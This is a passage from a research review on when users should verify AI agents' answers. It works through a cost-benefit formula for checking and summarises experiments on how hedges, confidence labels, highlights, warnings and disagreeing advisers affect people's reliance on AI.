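Each layer is worth opening if the extra benefit outweighs the extra effort. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI agents that check one another's work. Suppose a user who reads the contested points corrects 50% of errors, and one who also reads the full evidence corrects 80%. For an answer that is 85% likely to be right, the expected savings are as follows.

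| User | Loss from an error (minutes) | Saving from the contested points (cost: 2 minutes) | Extra saving from the full evidence (cost: 8 minutes) | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious reader | 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | short answer |
| Student | 30 | 2.25 | 1.35 | contested points |
| Publisher | 600 | 45 | 27 | full evidence |

The student, who had no reason to do a ten-minute check, now has a slight reason to do a two-minute one. Quick checks can also partly replace flags. The user who loses 60 minutes per error could read the contested points for every answer and lose 6.5 minutes on average, not much more than the 5.7 minutes with the flag. A developer with a poor detector may therefore help users more by making checks faster than by adding flags.

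There is some evidence that people want these layers. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues watched 12 people add new information to design documents and AI memory lists. Half first had the tool flag conflicts and then decided how to resolve each one, although it could have revised everything at once. Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload with this tool than with a more automated one. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, regardless of how certain the AI was. This doesn't show that they used the evidence to catch errors.

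The main danger of layers is that many users will read only the short answer, so the agent needs to mention any serious conflict there. If it put the advice against fasting in the second layer, a hurried user with diabetes would still see no sign of the conflict.

### Whether people can use the formula

Rough estimates of *p*, *d* and *L* are often good enough, which helps because most people couldn't estimate them well and nobody works them out before clicking a link. The publisher's expected saving is seven times the time a check takes, so even large errors in the estimates wouldn't change the decision. When the expected saving is close to the time a check takes, the wrong choice wastes little time. With a loss of 100 minutes, for example, checking takes 10 minutes and saves 12 on average, so a user who skips it is only 2 minutes worse off on average.

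Large, consistent misjudgements are more serious. Suppose a user would lose 200 minutes to an error, and they treat an answer that is 85% likely to be right as if it were 97% likely. They will expect checking to save 4.8 minutes and skip it, when it would save 24.

An experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggests that such misjudgements can be extreme. Participants answered film questions chosen so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With AI advice available, they got 17% right but said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. Without the payments, participants asked for advice more often and got only 10% right.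 Real agents are right far more often than the AI in this experiment, so trusting them is more reasonable.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether higher stakes make people more careful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each solved maze paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They also accepted fewer when the AI's path was drawn on the maze, which made it easier to check than a written list of turns. Both results fit the formula.

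*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes had the opposite effect. Its 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of virtual creatures. Those who were told that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn a larger bonus took longer over each image, but followed wrong AI advice more often. One possible explanation is a low *d*. Anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall, but Johnson's participants could only look at a difficult image again. If a check can't reveal the error, raising *L* makes people take longer without helping them find it. An agent that warns users about high stakes should therefore also give them something useful to check.

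Some losses, such as dangerously low blood sugar in someone who takes insulin, can't sensibly be expressed in minutes. The formula is still useful, because a large possible loss favours the check with the highest *d*, which here is probably asking a doctor.

Attention is also limited. *PA-User* (2026) simulates users who have a limited amount of effort. Each check uses some of it, and they can't make a check that needs more than they have left. When time is limited, users should start with the checks that save the most time per minute spent. If one ten-minute check would save 30 minutes and two three-minute checks would save 16 each, the two short checks are better. An agent could help by listing its flags in order of time saved per minute of checking, instead of the order in which the claims appear.

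Habit may matter more than calculation when people decide whether to check an answer. When *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how they verify answers, only a quarter described weighing the consequences of an error, and some said they followed their gut instinct. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who see many false alarms may come to override alerts out of habit. Real chat logs give weaker evidence of habit. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges and found that people who questioned one answer often questioned the next, but most of this pattern disappeared after accounting for differences between conversations. The logs also don't record whether users opened sources or searched elsewhere.

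People may also copy each other. In Biswas's simulations of 400 users, overreliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 when users became more inclined to accept unchecked answers after seeing others do so. Making other users' checks visible reversed the effect. The simulation assumes that people imitate each other, so a developer would need to test the idea with real users, perhaps by showing how many readers of a shared report had opened the sources behind a contested claim.

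## What people do when shown the AI's confidence

A flag saves time only if users check the flagged answers and leave most of the others alone. Researchers have tested whether people respond this way to several kinds of confidence signal, including hedging phrases, labels, percentages and coloured highlights. Some signals helped people catch errors, but others made them agree with the AI more often or check less.

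Villavicencio and colleagues point out that most older studies used systems that give one verdict with one probability. A search agent's answer contains many claims, so the agent's designer also has to decide which parts get a confidence level.

### Hedging phrases

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the US eight yes/no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Participants could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers with links, collected earlier from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

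One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like"). For the groups with AI, the middle columns of the table correspond to *x* and *y*, the rates at which people follow right answers and override wrong ones.

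| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the last column isn't the exact average of the other two. First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine percentage points, but the gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. People without the AI did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

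The hedges were random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by prompting people to look things up. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google".

In the impersonal group, random hedges also lowered people's accuracy when the AI was right, from 94.8% on unhedged answers to 83.1% on hedged ones. When the AI was wrong, hedges raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. According to the formula for final accuracy, the gain and loss cancel out when the AI is right about 57% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, putting an impersonal hedge on a random answer would lower their expected accuracy by about six points. A first-person hedge would lower it by about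 one point. These are rough figures from only eight questions, but they suggest that an agent that is usually right needs to put its hedges mainly on its errors.

The two phrases also led people to explain the AI's doubt differently. In the impersonal group, 51.5% of participants attributed it to conflicting or unreliable information or to a hard question, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. People who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations. An impersonal phrase may therefore be a better way to tell users that sources conflict, even though it had less effect on accuracy.

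First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). A company that chose its system's wording based on customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the version where users catch fewer errors.

How confident an answer sounds strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". All four percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance.

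### What readers infer without a label

People form an impression of an AI's confidence even when it doesn't state any. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers had calculated from its word probabilities. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and they answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

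People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This could be a problem for deep research agents, whose reports may seem more reliable just because they are long.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths, each with low-, medium- or high-confidence wording. Among the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Unlike Kim and colleagues' random hedges, this wording was informative about which answers to doubt. However, better estimates don't establish that people would make better decisions.

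### Confidence for the whole answer, each step or each word

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed confidence information helps. Their 192 participants, almost all with a university degree, answered eight yes/no medical questions from the same collection that Kim and colleagues had used. GPT-4o mini had answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. All participants saw the same answers, with links and a Google search panel beside them. They were split into four equal groups, one of which saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

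- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one uncertainty percentage.
- **Each step:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Each word:** red shading that was darker on less certain words. Participants could point at a word to see its percentage, or hide the shading below a chosen level.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all questions |
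|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.0% | 52.8% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.8% | 43.7% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 81.6% | 49.4% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% |

No display improved overall accuracy, and the differences were not statistically significant. The word-level display made people agree with the AI significantly more often. They seem to have agreed more with both its right and wrong answers, since the researchers found no sign that any display changed how well people told them apart.

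This looks like the invented flag that makes people accept more of everything. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, word-level marks would raise their final accuracy from about 79% to 83%, but people would catch fewer errors.

The step-level display reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The display also made people less confident in their own answers. One participant saw no need to verify because "the AI tool summarized all key information". The diagram may have felt like a check, although every argument and percentage in it came from the AI.

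The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives several click rates. The rates above come from its main comparison between groups. The paper also splits the step-level group's link clicks by whether the AI was right or wrong. The text gives 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, but a table gives 20.2% and 36.6%. Neither pair averages to the 31.8% above. In the table, too, the step-level group clicked about half as often as the group without uncertainty information.

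The experiment also can't separate the effect of detail from other differences between the displays. The word-level figures came from the model's word probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages the model stated. A bar, a diagram and red shading also look different. Some participants called the shading an "attention guide", and others found it "visual noise".

The researchers left the model's uncertainty estimates uncalibrated to test the kind of signal current systems might show. Better estimates might have changed people's behaviour. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got only half the answers right.

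### High and low confidence labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about possible designs. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

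These differences could affect how much people check. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" has less reason to check an important answer than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one. For example, the wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

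There were five indicator designs and a control with no indicator:

| Design | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Text label | "High confidence" or "low confidence" below the answer |
| Bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Sources | Icons of the sources |
| Sources and wording | Source icons, plus a sentence suggesting high or low confidence |

The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. This difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it is as large as the difference between right and wrong answers, which also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers found no sign that high confidence raised ratings less when the answer was wrong.

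The choice of design made little difference. People trusted text labels slightly more than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Many ratings were no different from those in the control group.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or overall impression. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell more after high confidence than after low confidence.

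Labels can still matter despite this result. A label is useful before the user knows whether the answer is right, and users of a search agent often never find out. The experiment can't show whether a well-calibrated label would improve decisions, because its labels had no connection to accuracy and it measured only what people thought of the answer and the chatbot. Participants didn't have to choose an answer or take any action, and they couldn't open a source from the screenshot.

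### Highlights that point to an error

The strongest evidence for highlighting comes from a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, which had 90 people, those using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using an ordinary search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on easy comparisons, but on one that the AI tended to get wrong, 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search-engine group.

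A second experiment tested whether colours could prevent such mistakes. All 120 participants used an AI search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw each measurement highlighted in green if the model gave it a probability above 50% and in red otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlights.

| Display | Accuracy on the hard comparison |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red and green highlights | 58% |
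| Red highlights only | 53% |

All three groups did about equally well on the two easy comparisons, so the highlights helped people catch errors without noticeably worsening their decisions when the AI was right.

The search records show how this happened. In the plain-text group, 19 people put the whole comparison into a single query in both the second task, where the AI was right, and the third, where it was wrong. Only 2 of the 19 asked a useful follow-up question in either task. In the two groups with highlights, 5 of the 24 people who made such a query in the second task followed it up (21%), compared with 15 of 31 in the third (48%).

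The researchers designed the experiment so that the highlights would be useful. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so errors tended to appear in red and a second query was likely to return the right numbers. In the formula for checking, *d*, the chance that checking repairs an error, was therefore unusually high. The experiment is good evidence that people will act on an accurate signal when a quick check can resolve their doubt. It doesn't show whether a real agent can produce signals that accurate.

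Other experiments with highlights have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe one by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. They also describe work by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in which highlighting the parts of AI-written code that programmers were most likely to need to edit helped them finish faster. Showing users what they will probably have to change may be more useful than showing how predictable each word was.

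Highlights can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the facts in their answers that came from the question. These highlights show where a fact came from, not how confident the model is, and an answer can copy its facts correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers, but they also tended to persuade people that wrong answers were right.

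### Designs that people prefer

People like detailed highlights but don't necessarily make better decisions with them. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of showing how likely each part of an answer was to be true, in two experiments with 208 people. Participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase according to its score, and they found it easier to check the answer's accuracy than when there was no colour. This doesn't show that they caught more errors, and a similar word-level display by Villavicencio and colleagues increased agreement with the AI.

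In an earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had rated a faulty answer as accurate trusted the model less after seeing highlighted scores that marked its errors. The researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand, so the highlights may have been more reliable than a real system's.

Hiding doubtful content can earn even more trust. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested several ways of handling less factual content with 148 people. The two that earned the most trust, which they call "opaque" and "ambiguity", did not make the answers seem worse. They discuss hiding such content as a way to build trust.

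Removing a contested claim, unlike removing a false one, may not be an improvement, since users might trust the agent more only because they know less about the dispute.

### General warnings

The simplest flag is a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on warnings and other cues and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They describe a trial by Kıyak and colleagues of medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Adding the "can make mistakes" notice didn't significantly change how much of its advice the students took.

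A notice like this is the same on every answer, so it doesn't help people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. It could still make people more careful overall, and some studies suggest it does. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust.

But general scepticism doesn't always help people reject particular errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Extra scepticism can also make people reject more right answers.

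More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a search agent might show the warning "I often miss updates published in the last month." Users would then know which answers to check and what to look for, although the developer would need test results to support the warning.

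### Why the results differ

Several designs changed what people thought of an answer, but fewer improved their decisions. The table compares designs from experiments that measured decisions.

| Design | Did the signal identify errors? | Could people find the right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | No, it was random | Often: people without AI got 74% right | Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% |
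| Impersonal hedge | No, it was random | Same questions | No significant gain in overall accuracy |
| Red highlights on measurements | Yes, by design | Usually, with a second query | Accuracy on the hard comparison rose from 26% to 53% or more |
| Uncertainty for the whole answer, each step or each word | Uncertain, as the estimates were uncalibrated | Often not | No gain in accuracy |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | No, it was on every answer | Not reported | No significant change in advice-taking |

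Spatharioti and colleagues' highlights, which were useful, appeared only on the numbers that decided the answer. If a model splits its probability between 34 and 47 cubic feet, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Marking every uncertain word also flags places where the probability is split between synonyms. The level of detail doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because these highlights were as detailed as the word-level marks in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, and both came from the model's word probabilities.

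Format probably matters too. Kim and colleagues' hedges replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so people saw the doubt before the conclusion. A percentage or diagram needs more interpretation, and the interviews suggest that people interpret percentages in very different ways. Warren and colleagues showed the same arbitrary confidence level as a label, a bubble or a percentage and found only small differences in perceptions, but they did not measure decisions. None of the experiments that measured decisions compared a phrase, a percentage and a highlight with the same signal at the same level of detail, so it is hard to say how much format affects decisions.

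Differences between the participants may explain why random hedges helped in one medical experiment while uncertainty displays didn't in another. When the AI was wrong, Kim and colleagues' participants got only 33% of questions right without hedges. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants got 53% right without uncertainty information, so they had less room to improve. Many of them said they already knew that AI makes mistakes, and the search panel beside each answer may have reminded them to check. The AI answers also differed between the two studies.

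Any signal helps less when the answer is hard to check. A second query could turn up the right answer about the SUVs, but a user checking a hard medical question may find several pages they can't evaluate. A confidence label on such an answer probably needs to come with something that makes checking easier, such as the sentence from a guideline that supports or contradicts the claim.

For now, the best-supported design is highlighting specific claims that are likely to be wrong and easy to check. For the question about same-sex marriage, an agent could highlight "38 countries" and add, "This number may be out of date. Check the date of the latest change." This wording is untested, and the evidence for highlighting comes mainly from one difficult task in which people compared SUVs.

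Another reason for caution is that the AI was right on only half of the questions in both medical studies. If it had been right 95% of the time, only about a third of participants would have seen any errors in eight questions. People who rarely see errors may respond to flags quite differently, so developers need to test flags at their agent's real error rate and over weeks of use.

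## What people do when shown that sources or advisers disagree

Users can see from a confidence level that an answer may be wrong, but an agent that shows where its sources disagree also gives them another answer to consider. Most experiments on this have used stand-ins for conflicting web pages, such as two analyses by the same AI, a second AI, another person, or several answers to one question. People caught more errors in some of these experiments, but in others they ignored the disagreement or became warier of both right and wrong answers.

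### Agreement persuaded people, and disagreement did nothing

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with photos, data such as mileage and registration year, and advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had run the model on each listing once with only the photos, once with only the data, and once with both. Everyone saw the advice based on both, and half of the participants also saw the two separate assessments. Half of the people with the separate assessments and half of those without them also saw explanations, which made four groups of 60.

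Three car experts set the right answers. The researchers then picked listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, whether the separate assessments agreed or disagreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the advice was right, but participants had no way to learn this because they got no feedback.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final accuracy |
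|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Advice and separate assessments, each with an explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

With the richest display, people followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often than with the plainest, but they overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. Final accuracy was still 5.1 points higher because the advice was usually right. Even the best group scored below the 75% they would have reached by copying the advice every time.

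Some of these differences could be due to chance. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, which was statistically significant, but the 2.2-point gain from the separate assessments was not. The fall in overrides wasn't significant across the four groups, but it was when the researchers compared everyone who saw the separate assessments (35.8%) with everyone who didn't (41.9%).

The separate assessments changed behaviour only when they agreed.

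| Separate assessments | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the assessments agreed, they caught a third fewer errors. They may have treated the two assessments as independent evidence, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) in which people took agreement among related sources as extra proof, although the researchers had said that only separate sources should count. A search agent that writes "five sources agree" could have the same effect, even if all five pages reprint one press release.

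There are several possible reasons why showing people the disagreement had no effect. The display didn't tell them what a conflict meant for the advice. Each explanation covered only its own assessment, and the researchers' instructions for the combined explanation banned wording that would reveal a conflict. The photo-based assessment also tended to rate prices as reasonable, so people may not have taken its disagreement seriously. Some people may not have looked at the assessments at all, and the researchers didn't record whether they did.

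Even when people couldn't see the dispute, they overrode wrong advice more often on disputed listings (46.2%) than on undisputed ones (37.5%). The errors in the disputed listings may have been easier to spot. But only eight listings of each kind had wrong advice, so the difference could also be chance.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Using the formula for final accuracy, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, the effect of the richest used-car display compared with the plainest is:

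change in final accuracy = 9.6*a* − 8.4(1 − *a*) percentage points

This is zero when *a* is about 47%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the richer display would raise their accuracy by almost 9 points. With an AI that was right 35% of the time, the display would lower their accuracy by about 2 points.

The break-even point is higher for listings where the assessments agreed. There, showing the agreement led people to follow right advice 9.2 percentage points more often but override wrong advice 12.5 points less often, so it helps only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. An agent could easily be right more often than that on ordinary questions and less often on contested ones. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the agent is on the kind of claim where the display will appear.

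These break-even points are rough. People would probably grow more suspicious of an AI that was wrong half the time, especially if they found out about its mistakes. If the fall in overrides across the four groups was due to chance, the richest display would do no harm at any level of accuracy.

### Second opinions made people warier of everything

Visible disagreement had a much stronger effect when it came from another adviser. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave advice on each review and was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw the judgement of another crowd worker. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

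All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) but increased underreliance (rejecting right advice). Second opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most often reduced overreliance by 12.0 percentage points and increased underreliance by 6.1. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, those changes lower final accuracy by about 1.6 points, although the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy. Such a second opinion raises accuracy if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time and lowers it if the AI is right more often, which is the reverse of the used-car result.

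People had good reason to ignore many of these dissenting opinions. Workers in the 30% group disagreed with the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews, but the AI was wrong on only 5, so it was right in at least 9 of the 14 disputes. Yet when a worker disagreed, people became less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When a worker agreed, people didn't become more likely to follow the AI, as the people who judged used cars had.

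In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the same second opinions came from another AI. This made little difference, but two of the four kinds of second opinion significantly lowered accuracy.

The third experiment, with 336 people, let participants ask for a second opinion, but only about a third did. Underreliance still rose in the groups that had this option, and the apparent fall in overreliance was no longer significant. However, the 31 people who asked for opinions from the workers who usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of wrong advice, compared with 61% in a matched group without the option, and showed no significant rise in underreliance. This was an exploratory comparison of very few people, and those who choose to ask may also be more careful in ways the matching missed.

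Giving people the reasons for a dissenting opinion doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of an AI that highlighted the words behind its prediction. When a second AI contradicted the first and highlighted its own evidence, people accepted wrong advice less often than when they saw one AI with one explanation. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. If it stayed exactly the same, people rejected one more piece of correct advice for each additional piece of wrong advice they rejected.

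The second AI disagreed with the first on all 20 reviews, so disagreement alone couldn't help people choose which advice to doubt. People who saw both AIs agreed with the first about as often as a separate group who judged the reviews without any AI. The dissent seems to have cancelled the first AI's influence, leaving people with their own judgement, which was right about 61% of the time on this task. Little accuracy was lost because the researchers had picked reviews on which the first AI was right only 60% of the time, but the loss could have been large with a more accurate AI.

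Who makes the opposing case may also matter. Another group in the same experiment saw a single AI highlight the words for and against its own prediction. This group accepted significantly more wrong advice than the group that saw a second AI disagree with the first, although both groups saw evidence on both sides.

### One AI that argues both sides or contradicts itself

An agent could also argue against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems that few of them could solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. Five groups of 25 people each saw the answers displayed in a different way.

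| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |

Showing arguments for and against an answer improved both rates compared with showing the answer alone, as a good flag should. A one-sided argument mostly made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided display improved both rates, but in their figures the summary also improved both by smaller amounts, and the full reasoning improved both very slightly. Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of around seven points could easily be due to chance.

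The effect also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Among those who thought they might solve a problem with more time, 64.0% of judgements were right with the two-sided display and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 61.5% were right with the two-sided display and 80.0% with the answer alone. The second comparison probably rests on very few judgements, but it raises the possibility that people might abandon a right answer after reading an argument against it.

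Showing people several answers to the same question can reveal a conflict without any argument. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. ChatGPT wrote the passages, and the researchers edited them so that some gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable but did better on comprehension questions. Both effects were clearest with two passages.

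Three passages worked less well. When Lee and colleagues estimated the effects for AI models of different accuracy, reading three passages lowered both comprehension and how capable people thought the AI was. This suggests that an agent should show the two main positions instead of every version it found. But the experiment used only one question, and understanding two conflicting passages is easier than working out which is right.

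### Two AIs on a quiz team

People can learn how much an AI's agreement is worth if they find out who was right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On questions a team answered together, the players first agreed on a guess, then saw each AI's answer, confidence level and explanation before settling on a final answer. The players' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI and 81.7% for the final answers.

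Agreement between the AIs strongly influenced the teams. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one was right. Agreement could also mislead teams, who gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases overall but in more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

Teams did worst when one AI made the same mistake as the team. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all opportunities to adopt a right answer. Similarly, a search agent's user who already believes that fasting is good for diabetes may see one page for it and one against it, and take the first as confirmation.

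Over the tournament, the share of AI disagreements in which teams picked the right AI rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Unlike the people who judged used cars, the teams could see how their AIs had performed and adjust. They could also compare the AIs' explanations. In one game, one AI backed the players' guess with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the wording of the question.

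This was an observational study of experts who enjoy hard questions, so Gor and colleagues can't be certain what caused the improvement. Users of a search agent rarely get such feedback, but the agent could tell them how often it has been right when its sources disagreed.

### Contradictions that readers can settle

None of these experiments tested an AI answer that points out a conflict between web pages. The closest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people received hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers.

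| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them agree less with wrong answers but not with right ones. In a final questionnaire, 45 people wrote that they had answered differently from the AI when the linked pages contradicted it. The display didn't mention any conflict, so people had to open a linked page to find one, and most never did.

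Some of the explanations also contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Several participants noticed that this is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent and 83.3% when they were consistent.

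This second result is weaker evidence. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the 12 wrong explanations rather than being added by Kim and colleagues, so the answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the right answers had an inconsistent explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers whose explanations were inconsistent.

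Both kinds of contradiction had two advantages over the used-car display. They appeared mainly when the answer was wrong, and an ordinary reader could settle them by dividing two numbers or reading a page. Even so, people agreed with most of the wrong answers.

### When showing both sides misleads

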